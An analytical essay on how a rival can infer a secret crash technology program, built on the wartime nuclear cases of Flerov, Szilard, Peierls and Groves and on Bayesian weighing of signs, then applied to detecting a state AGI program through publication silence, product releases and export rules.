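# Detecting a rival's decision to launch a crash technology program: nuclear cases and AGI projects

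## What a crash program is and how an outsider might infer one

A crash program is a project that a government gives top priority, money and people to finish it as fast as possible, with cost secondary. The best-known case is the American Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. F. G. Gosling, a historian at the US Department of Energy, puts its cost at more than $2 billion in *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb* (1999), and the National Park Service counts over 130,000 people who worked on it. Governments usually hide such programs because a rival that learns of one may start its own or try to wreck it. Rivals have to infer the program from indirect signs, such as journals that stop publishing on the subject, scientists who move, orders for unusual materials, new factories, and spies' reports.

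Most of what we know about inferring a rival's crash program comes from the nuclear programs of the 1940s, because the archives now show both what each government decided and what its rivals believed at the time. People now ask how to detect a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that would match people across nearly all intellectual work. Some officials and developers expect AGI to give a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, and a state that decided to race for it would have reasons to keep that decision secret, much as the governments of the 1940s did.

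### Research, capability and decision

An outsider may want to know whether a rival is researching a weapon, whether it could build one, or whether it has decided to build one. Outsiders can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Research is the easiest to establish and usually the least informative. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of an atomic bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did. News that a country had physicists working on uranium was therefore very weak evidence of a crash program.

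Assessing capability takes more judgment. Military analysts can count tanks, but Houghton (2013) points out in *The Principal Uncertainty* that scientific intelligence deals mainly with future potential, and analysts tend to extrapolate from their general opinion of a nation's science. American scientists thought very highly of German physics, so they feared a German bomb before they had much evidence of one.

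Here, "decision" means a government's commitment to a crash program. A state can have the capability and decline to use it. It can also commit before it knows that the device will work. In a December 1942 report held by the National Security Archive, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, told President Roosevelt that there was "a very high probability" of an atomic explosive, which is well short of certainty. Roosevelt approved the factories twelve days later.

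### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. The reaction produces heat when it is controlled, and causes an explosion when it is uncontrolled and there is enough of the right material.

The hard part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the right material. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), only 1 part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element that differs in weight) that can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. One route to a bomb is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by about one percent, so an enrichment plant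 has to exploit that small difference many times. Gaseous diffusion, for example, pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, each of which lets slightly more of the lighter molecules through.

The other route is plutonium, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Its advantage is that chemists can separate it from uranium. But a country must build large reactors, feed them tons of very pure uranium, and then process the intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding.

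A bomb program ends in large plants. In November 1941 an American committee estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Only about 1 part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, so even perfect recovery would take between 280 kilograms and 14 metric tons of natural uranium, and real plants recover far less. A few dozen physicists can study fission in an ordinary institute, but they cannot make kilograms of uranium-235 there. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the American enrichment plants, housed about 75,000 workers, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. This jump in scale gives an outsider the best chance of telling a decision to build a bomb from research, although it only becomes visible once construction starts.

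### When the governments decided

Even with the archives open, the American decision is hard to date. Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a panel of British physicists, reported that a uranium bomb could be ready in about two years. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* credits that report with helping the American effort "turn the corner". Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible but to stop short of production.

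On 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the leaders of the uranium work met to discuss a new policy that "called for an all-out effort", according to the official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Roosevelt gave his own approval in a handwritten note that begins "V.B. OK". Historians usually date it to 19 January 1942, though the physicist Cameron Reed has asked whether it was written on 19 June. In *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, dated 11 March, Roosevelt (1942) wrote that time was "very much of the essence" and demanded "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads this memo as authority to build weapons and not just to study whether they were feasible. By that spring, according to the Department of Energy, the project had a clear goal and plenty of money but too little time, which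 is close to a definition of a crash program. The full-scale plants were not approved until 28 December 1942.

A spy who had copied Roosevelt's October instruction would have correctly reported that the Americans were only doing research, but within about five months that report would have been badly wrong.

| Date | Government | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Britain | The MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible in about two years | Recommendation |
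| 9 October 1941 | United States | Roosevelt orders fast work but no production | Research |
| December 1941 to March 1942 | United States | Roosevelt and Bush adopt an all-out effort aimed at a bomb | Decision, taken in steps |
| First half of 1942 | Germany | The authorities choose not to launch an industrial effort | Research |
| 28 September 1942 | Soviet Union | Stalin's war cabinet orders a study of whether a bomb is possible | Research |
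| 28 December 1942 | United States | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants, with $500 million itemized | Crash program |
| 20 August 1945 | Soviet Union | Stalin creates a Special Committee to build a bomb | Decision, crash program |

Historians still dispute the reasons for the German choice, which left a research effort in place. According to Gosling, the Germans were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at its start.

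Many accounts date the Soviet bomb program from September 1942, when the state restarted nuclear research, but Stalin had not yet ordered a crash program. The State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) directed the Academy of Sciences to resume research and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The equipment it ordered was laboratory equipment. Five months later, a progress report by the Council of the People's Commissars, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), recorded that the new nuclear laboratory existed under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but that one of the uranium separation devices was still only a draft. Kurchatov's laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025).

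The order of August 1945, by contrast, put Lavrenty Beria, the chief of the secret police, at the head of a Special Committee with its own staff and its own account at the State Bank (State Defense Committee 1945). The committee was to find uranium at home and abroad, organize an industry to process it, and produce a bomb. The order also moved the minister of munitions from his job to the project and barred all outside bodies from asking about the work. Some of these measures were bound to leave traces, including the minister's change of job and the search for uranium in countries as far away as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia.

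### From signs to odds

A sign is anything an outsider can observe that is more likely if the program exists than if it does not. In the late 1960s and 1970s, analysts at the CIA experimented with a standard piece of probability theory, Bayes' theorem, for weighing such signs. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives it in its simplest form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

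The prior odds are an outsider's odds that the program exists before observing the sign, and the posterior odds are the outsider's odds after observing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of observing the sign if the program exists, divided by the probability of observing it if the program does not exist.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a rival crash program at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rival's best physicists then stop attending conferences. The analyst thinks the chance of this is 60 percent if there is a program and 10 percent if there is none, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60 percent.

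The strength of a sign as evidence depends on the ratio of its probability if there is a crash program to its probability if there isn't. People often forget the second probability, but a sign that fits a program perfectly is nearly worthless if it is almost as likely without one. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Nicholas Schweitzer imagines an analyst who sees a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst is 99 percent sure that the minister would say this if an attack were coming, but 80 percent sure that he would say it if one weren't, so the estimate rises only to 12 percent.

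The starting estimate matters just as much. The sign with a ratio of 6 raises an estimate of 2 percent to only 11 percent, but raises one of 50 percent to 86 percent. Analysts' starting estimates can also differ widely. In August 1969 the CIA asked six of its senior analysts how likely a Soviet attack on China was within the next month, and their answers ranged from 20 to 85 percent, according to Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*. A sign would have needed a ratio of about 23 to raise the lowest estimate to the highest.

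A new weapon has no track record on which to base a prior, so people reason from their own situation. The MAUD report, in the text published by the Nuclear Museum, argued that no nation would want to be caught without so decisive a weapon, and that the British line of work would probably occur to any capable physicist. Both arguments were reasonable and supported a high prior on a German program, but neither rested on evidence from Germany, and they led toward the wrong answer.

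**Signs with a common cause.** Suppose that, besides the missing conference guests, the rival's journals stop printing fission papers and its laboratories turn visitors away. Each sign alone might have a ratio of 6. Multiplying all three gives 216, which would raise the analyst's estimate from 20 percent to 98. But one wartime secrecy rule could produce all three signs. Once the analyst has inferred the rule from the first sign, the other two are likely with or without a crash program, so their ratios fall to about 1 and the estimate should stay near 60 percent. The CIA's remedy was crude but sound. Fisk describes merging items that referred to the same event before anyone rated them, and Schweitzer had analysts rate only one item from any overlapping set.

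The phrase "no crash program" can also mislead an analyst, because it covers both a rival that ignores fission and a rival that studies it seriously. Zlotnick describes the same problem with invasions. By the time troops move to the border, earlier threats have already convinced the analyst that the big power is at least applying pressure, and the troop movement is about as likely if it is only applying pressure as if it plans to invade. Suppose an analyst gives a rival a 50 percent chance of doing nothing, 30 percent of doing only research, and 20 percent of running a crash program. Signs that are equally likely under research and a crash program can rule out "nothing", but however many arrive, they cannot raise the estimate for a crash program above 40 percent (20 out of the remaining 50). To go higher, the analyst needs a sign that research alone would rarely produce, such as a very large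 factory.

**Signs that stay absent.** If a sign raises the odds when it appears, its absence must lower them. In the first example, the physicists would have a 40 percent chance of continuing to attend conferences if there were a program and a 90 percent chance if there were none. The ratio for their continued attendance is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, which lowers the estimated probability of a program from 20 percent to 10. Fisk's analysts could use evidence of this kind in 1969, when a week in which Moscow called up no reservists counted against war. But absence is evidence only if the outsider would have noticed the sign. An agency with no sources near a rival's laboratories learns almost nothing from a lack of reports. Schweitzer accounts for this by asking analysts how likely it was that only the listed events would "occur (and be seen)".

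Zlotnick warns that evidence about current policy loses value with time because governments change their minds. He also separates evidence that reflects a decision from evidence that might cause one. The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made a Soviet crash program much more likely, and Stalin ordered one two weeks later, but the bombing was not evidence of what he had already ordered. Zlotnick also warns that analysts may distrust a source because its report seems unlikely. In 1962 they discounted Cuban refugees who reported missiles near Havana, partly because they thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish. Analysts who reason this way count their prior twice, first as the starting point and again as a reason to reject the reports that should have changed it.

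The formula cannot correct a bad judgment about a single sign, and its record at the CIA is limited. In the 1969 trial, it gave five of the six analysts lower estimates of the probability of war than their own intuition did, and no war came. Schweitzer's later studies were also right in cases where nothing happened, so none of these results shows that the method would catch a surprise. A more modest use is to record each judgment separately, so that colleagues can see which item they disagree about.

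### False alarms and misses

An outsider can raise a false alarm by concluding that a nonexistent program exists, or can miss a real one. The wartime fear of a German crash program was a false alarm. The American error about the Soviet Union was closer to a miss, although it concerned the program's speed more than its existence. According to Houghton, the consensus put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

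Given the same evidence, a government can avoid more misses only by accepting more false alarms. Where it should draw the line depends on how much harm each error would do. If a miss would be ten times as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Roosevelt seems to have reasoned roughly this way in October 1939, when he approved the first uranium research. In Gosling's account, he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a bomb, a reason to act that did not require him to think a German bomb likely. A government can therefore be right to act on an alarm that turns out to be false, though a rival may see that response and start a program of its own.

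## When scientists stop publishing

Scientific journals are the easiest source to watch, because a rival needs only a library. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on uranium fission. He correctly concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. But the silence began as a private arrangement among physicists, well before the American government decided to build a bomb, and it nearly failed.

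### How physicists arranged the silence

The idea of withholding results came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about nuclear weapons since before anyone knew of fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected he was after money because he had patented his ideas.

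News of fission reached New York in January 1939, and Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi wanted to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard wanted to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

At about this time, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris that read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard concluded that Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, must be working on fission. Szilard was right, but the evidence was poor. Joliot had started only after the man to whom the telegram was addressed had left Paris, so the telegram may well have concerned something else.

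Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February, warning that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that he might later cable to propose a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that probably every nuclear laboratory was studying fission but saying nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction requires.

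The Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold the papers back. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along with the plan although he doubted that anyone could keep such results secret.

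Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would honor an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If someone else published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. An American news release had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of earlier work in Washington, so the secret seemed to be out already. In his last cable, Joliot wrote that his opinion was "to publish now".

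On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One warned the British government and others wrote to two German ministries, so publishing the estimate helped start official uranium research in at least two countries.

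When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the neutral United States continued, and their government did little to help Szilard stop them. As late as April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. They had already begun withholding individual papers. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor. Columbia asked Fermi to keep quiet about his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and never obtained enough of the rare heavy hydrogen they tried to use instead. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that, without his realizing it, described the plutonium route to a bomb.

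On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, and he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. He asked them to send every paper on fission to his committee, which would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest privately. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

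### When the silence began

Accounts differ by almost a year on when fission papers disappeared from journals. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had discovered fission with Fritz Strassmann, said in 1945 that British and American journals had published nothing on it since January 1940, according to transcripts quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). *Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from the Ioffe Institute in St. Petersburg, where Flerov had worked, puts the disappearance in mid-1940. Kovalchuk and colleagues, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, put it at the end of that year.

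The letter from Berkeley rules out Hahn's date for the United States. Hahn was speaking from memory five years later, and January 1940 fits the British silence better, though that silence was incomplete at first. The historian David Holloway gives an example in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Around the start of the war, Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms.

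The best date for the halt in American publishing is the summer of 1940, when Breit's committee took over. A reader abroad would have noticed later, because journals took time to arrive and a gap becomes noticeable only after some months. That may explain why some accounts date the halt to the end of the year.

The exact date matters less than its distance from the government's decision.

| Country | When open work on fission stopped | What the government decided |
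|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1939 | To build a bomb, in late summer 1941 |
| Germany | September 1939 | Never launched a crash program |
| United States | Summer 1940 | All-out effort, adopted from December 1941 to March 1942 |
| Soviet Union | Summer 1941 | Crash program, August 1945 |

In all four countries, scientists stopped publishing before any crash program began, and in Germany none followed. If a Soviet physicist had noticed the gap in American publications in the autumn of 1940 and reported a crash program, he would have raised a false alarm. The all-out American effort was still more than a year away, and as late as April 1940 the US government's uranium committee had been, in Weart's words, "all but inactive".

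### Flerov's inference

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, working under Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad, discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Kurchatov insisted on a control experiment, so they repeated the work at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays as the cause. The *Physical Review* printed their short report that summer, in the same weeks that American physicists were withdrawing their own papers. The discovery was important, so Flerov had good reason to expect other laboratories to check, cite or dispute it.

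Flerov joined the army after the German invasion of June 1941. That December he got leave to travel to Kazan, where the Academy of Sciences had moved, and argued there for work on a bomb. His colleagues listened and did nothing. In early 1942 he looked through the foreign journals. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Nobody abroad had responded to the paper on spontaneous fission.
2. Nobody had published anything else of substance on fission either, although the subject had filled the journals in 1939.
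3. The physicists who had led the field had no new papers on it.
4. The subject still had plenty of open questions, and the best people in a field don't all lose interest in it at once. They were probably still working, and someone was holding back the results.
5. The likeliest reason to hide work on fission in wartime was a weapon.

In one of his letters, he pointed out that even the sequels promised in earlier papers had not appeared. A physicist who loses interest may drop a topic, but he is less likely to leave a promised second part unpublished.

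Flerov wrote to at least three people. He sent Kurchatov technical proposals. According to Dyakov and Gurevich, these amounted to a first sketch of a Soviet atomic bomb, and Kurchatov later used the material in one of his early reports to the government. Flerov also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet. He told Kaftanov that the first state to make a nuclear bomb would be able to dictate its terms to the world, complained of half a year of idleness, and asked for work on a larger scale than before the war. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

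Kurchatov and Kaftanov both confirmed that they had received letters from Flerov. It is still unclear what happened to the originals he sent to the government, so we don't know whether Stalin ever read his. Flerov was lucky to have written to Kaftanov, who already understood fission because he had visited Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the brief period of Soviet-German friendship.

On 5 June 1942 a government commission agreed to release Flerov and some other physicists from the army, but only until the end of the year. Abram Ioffe, the director of Flerov's old institute, pressed for his full release, and Flerov rejoined the staff on 20 August. Ioffe also drafted the order restarting uranium research, which Stalin signed on 28 September.

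It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letters. In a 1985 memoir, Kaftanov gave two reasons for appealing to the State Defense Committee with Ioffe: Flerov's warning and a notebook about atomic energy that Soviet troops had taken from a German officer. *The Secret of the "Atomic Notebook"* (Builo, 2018) treats the notebook as the trigger, but the notebook's exact contents remain unknown, and Kaftanov misremembered how the army had obtained it. Soviet spies had also delivered a British report on the bomb in October 1941, months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. A review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books finds it unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. The safest reading is that Flerov's warning helped persuade Kaftanov, and that Kaftanov and Ioffe then helped start a small research project.

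Later accounts simplify the story. Builo describes the official Soviet version, in which Flerov's letter to Stalin prompted the country's scientists to build the bomb alone. This version was useful because it left out the spies. In Scientific Russia's *Georgij Flerov*, the lieutenant finds the foreign magazines by accident. A second Scientific Russia profile says he was recalled from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, but the dates from his own institute contradict this.

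### What made this silence informative

The obvious objection to Flerov's reasoning is that scientists publish less in wartime anyway. Many physicists in Britain and America left their laboratories to work on radar and other weapons. McMillan, whose letter had caused the protests of June 1940, left Berkeley for radar work that November, so his disappearance from the uranium literature was poor evidence of a bomb program.

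The lack of response to Flerov's paper was weak evidence of secrecy, because scientists overlook many good papers and the war had disrupted contact between countries. Suppose the chance of no response was 30 percent without secrecy and nearly 100 percent with it. The likelihood ratio would then be only a little over 3, meaning that the lack of response was about three times as likely under secrecy.

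The gap across the whole field was much stronger evidence, because Flerov knew how much physicists had published before. Suppose, for illustration, that the journals used to print two substantial papers on fission a month, arriving at random. He would expect 12 in six months, and the probability of seeing none would be e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000. If war work cut all of physics by half, he would expect six, and the probability of seeing none would be e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. Even if it cut output by three-quarters, the probability would be only about 5 percent. War work could account for a thinner literature on fission, but it does not easily explain why the important part of that literature vanished while the *Physical Review* went on printing other physics.

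One weakness of the calculation is that it treats each paper as independent. If a single radar laboratory had hired most of the country's fission physicists, their papers would have stopped together. An outsider would have to check whether those physicists had also stopped publishing on everything else.

Flerov had good grounds for inferring secrecy, but weaker grounds for inferring a weapons program from it. Breit's censorship would have produced the same gap in publications whether the government was spending $2 billion or almost nothing, so Flerov could not tell from the gap whether there was a crash program or just worried physicists doing research. His conclusion was correct partly because he looked as late as April 1942.

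An American who applied Flerov's argument to the Soviet Union in 1941 would have inferred a bomb program about four years too early. That year Zeldovich and Khariton published the first half of a long review of fission. They sent the promised second half, which contained a correct estimate of the critical mass, to the same journal that year, but it did not appear until 1983. Kurchatov, the most prominent organizer in the field, also dropped out of sight. But Soviet nuclear research had practically stopped, and Kurchatov was in Sevastopol, protecting warships against magnetic mines. He and his colleagues demagnetized more than 50 ships between late August and late October.

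A gap in the literature is most useful in practice for directing other kinds of search. Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific espionage for Soviet foreign intelligence, also noticed the missing uranium papers. He asked his officers in several countries to find out which laboratories were doing the work.

### Why the Germans made nothing of it

German physicists had access to the same evidence, but there is no sign that Hahn or his colleagues drew Flerov's conclusion during the war. Hahn's remark about the missing papers comes from Farm Hall, the English house where the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. He also recalled one exception to the silence, a Russian paper on spontaneous fission, which Wellerstein thinks was probably Flerov's. When the scientists tried to remember what they had known of American work, they recalled only a few details from 1940. Hahn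 had received scientific material from two American collaborators, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had heard from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric.

Wellerstein's explanation is that the Germans were overconfident. They believed they were well ahead, and even expected the Allies to want to buy their reactor research after the war. In the odds formula, their prior was so low that a moderately strong sign would not have raised their estimate much. They also don't seem to have looked for signs.

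German physicists may also have been misled by their own experience. They had been withholding papers since September 1939, yet their government had not launched a crash program, so silence may have seemed normal in wartime. Flerov had a more personal reason to look, since he had published a discovery and was waiting for a response.

The Americans did worry that the Germans might work it out. In June 1944 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, learned that the authorities had caught some German agents on arrival in the United States. His security staff wanted to use them to report that America was doing nothing on atomic energy. Groves overruled them, according to a passage from Stan Norris's biography of the general that Norris posted under Wellerstein's essay. The message instead named people at certain universities who were supposedly doing a little work but had nothing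 to do with the project. Groves reasoned that the Germans would find a small academic effort more believable than none, which was sensible given how busy the field had been. But Wellerstein points out that a careful reader in Berlin should still have asked what had become of Fermi.

### Would silence reveal an AGI project?

Flerov could treat silence as evidence because physicists had published nearly everything until 1940. The leading American AI companies stopped publishing so openly years ago, and a government program is not needed to explain why. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI that it considered strategic, in some cases for six months.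 Publishing can give competitors, for free, what a company may have spent a great deal of money and computing power to learn, such as which training method works.

Chinese companies have been more open than American ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason. It also published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it. Alibaba has done much the same with its Qwen models. American companies have released some weights too, including those of OpenAI's gpt-oss models in August 2025, but they keep their strongest models closed. In late 2026 the best models with public weights are Chinese, and they trail the best closed ones by some months. Silence from DeepSeek would therefore be stronger evidence of a crash program than silence from OpenAI, because it would be a bigger change.

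American companies still publish results. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a central conjecture in computer science. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm without human input. Outsiders learned what an unreleased model could do, but very little about how Anthropic had made it. The equivalent in 1940 would have been to announce a working reactor but keep the work on carbon secret.

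Sometimes a company says openly what it is withholding. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This is close to Szilard's 1939 argument, except that the concern now includes competing companies as well as hostile governments.

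A declared redaction of this kind shows a rival state that the evidence exists, roughly what it concerns, and that an outside evaluator took it seriously. But it is poor evidence of a government crash program, because Anthropic would have had the same reasons to redact the material if no government were involved. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. The redaction is much better evidence that the company has made valuable progress.

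On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which may soon give Chinese companies a legal reason to publish less. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

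The exemption means that old papers and released weights would stay available, so outsiders would still have a baseline for measuring a later drop in publication. But a cautious company might delay a new release while its lawyers check the list, and if many companies did so at once, it could look as if Beijing had ordered them to hide a state project. Publication on the listed technologies will probably decline somewhat once the rules take effect, and that decline shouldn't count as evidence of a crash program. A sudden silence on AI topics outside the list would be harder to attribute to the rules.

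Comparing companies helps in judging why they have stopped publishing. If one Chinese laboratory stops while its competitors carry on under the same rules, export law is a poor explanation. Ordinary commercial secrecy is unlikely to explain why several American competitors all stop publishing on one narrow subject in the same month, because each previously had its own reasons to publish or withhold. They might be following a government order, or they might have agreed among themselves on safety grounds, as nuclear physicists did in 1940. A gap in university researchers' publications on a subject would be stronger evidence than a gap in a company's, because university researchers usually have no product to protect.

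Products may be a better sign than papers. A company that keeps its methods secret for profit still has to sell something, and leading developers now release products very often. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counted four Google DeepMind releases in seven weeks. If releases came at random at that pace, eight weeks would pass without one only about 1 percent of the time. Launches tend to cluster, however, so an analyst would wait much longer before worrying. A government that took over a company's best researchers and most of its computing power would probably slow its launches, and customers would notice even if the company had never published a paper.

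A government could hide a crash AGI program for a while by letting the company keep selling modest updates, which is Groves's trick of admitting to a small effort to conceal a large one. Leading companies already have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so outsiders could not easily tell when that gap began to widen.

The closest modern equivalent of what Flerov saw would be a laboratory that used to release papers and weights every few months but stopped releasing either, left promised follow-ups unpublished and launched no new products, while similar companies in the same country carried on as before. A company running out of money can look the same from outside, so a rival would next want to know whether the laboratory's researchers were still working, and where.

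## Where the leading scientists are

A crash program needs people who already understand the subject, and a new subject has few of them. The government has to take them away from teaching and other war work, and usually has to gather them near the equipment. Whether they are still at their usual posts is therefore evidence of whether a program exists. An outsider can often learn where professors are from sources that nobody treats as secret, such as course lists and thesis acknowledgments.

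Leading scientists who are still in their usual posts are usually stronger evidence against a crash program than missing scientists are for one. In wartime a physicist may leave for radar work or the army, so his absence gives an outsider little evidence of a bomb program. But a government that wants a bomb as soon as possible can hardly leave its nuclear physicists teaching undergraduates.

### The German lecture lists

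According to Houghton, Britain's MAUD Committee first met in April 1940 and almost immediately listed the German scientists a bomb project would need. The British later searched German periodicals and university course offerings for their names.

Rudolf Peierls did some of this work himself and described it in the American Institute of Physics recording *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*. British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out what the Germans were doing. He suggested following the people most likely to be involved, to see whether they were away from their universities or had a lot of visitors. He put Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and Germany's leading theoretical physicist, at the top of his list. The intelligence officers found this peculiar because Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and they had no record that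 he had left Britain.

Peierls was horrified, and decided to do his own intelligence work from publications. His helper was Klaus Fuchs, a younger refugee physicist who joined him in Birmingham in 1941 and was also spying for the Soviet Union. Their best source was the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, a journal that listed the physics lectures at every German university each semester. Peierls thought the Germans couldn't fake the lists, because people at a university would notice if a listed professor wasn't lecturing. Almost all the German physicists were in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. A similar list for Britain or America would have looked very different, he said, and not only because of atomic energy.

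Heisenberg, unlike the others, wasn't on the lists. A student at his university, Leipzig, published what was obviously a thesis on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg, but thanked another professor for his help. Heisenberg did give a formal lecture in Vienna, but the material was old. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something".

Peierls also checked who was summarizing other people's papers in an abstracting journal. Several of them covered nuclear physics and isotope separation, including Karl Wirtz, an experimentalist close to Heisenberg. This gave him a list of people who were probably involved, though he admitted he missed some. His overall impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

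Peierls gave no date for this conclusion, but his joint work with Fuchs took place between the spring of 1941, when Fuchs arrived, and the end of 1943, when both men left for the United States. Germany had no crash program at any point in that period, so Peierls was right whenever he reached it.

This kind of evidence can be strong. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an outsider checks on ten specialists and finds exactly one missing. Each specialist has a 15 percent chance of being away on ordinary war work, and a crash program would raise the chance of being away to 60 percent. If the absences are independent, finding exactly one missing is about 220 times as likely without a crash program as with one. An outsider who had put the chance of a program at 50 percent should lower it to below 1 percent.

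But if a crash program let most professors keep their posts and work on the bomb part-time, so that each had only a 20 percent chance of being missing, the same observation would lower the estimate only from 50 percent to 44 percent. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on the assumption that a crash program moves people.

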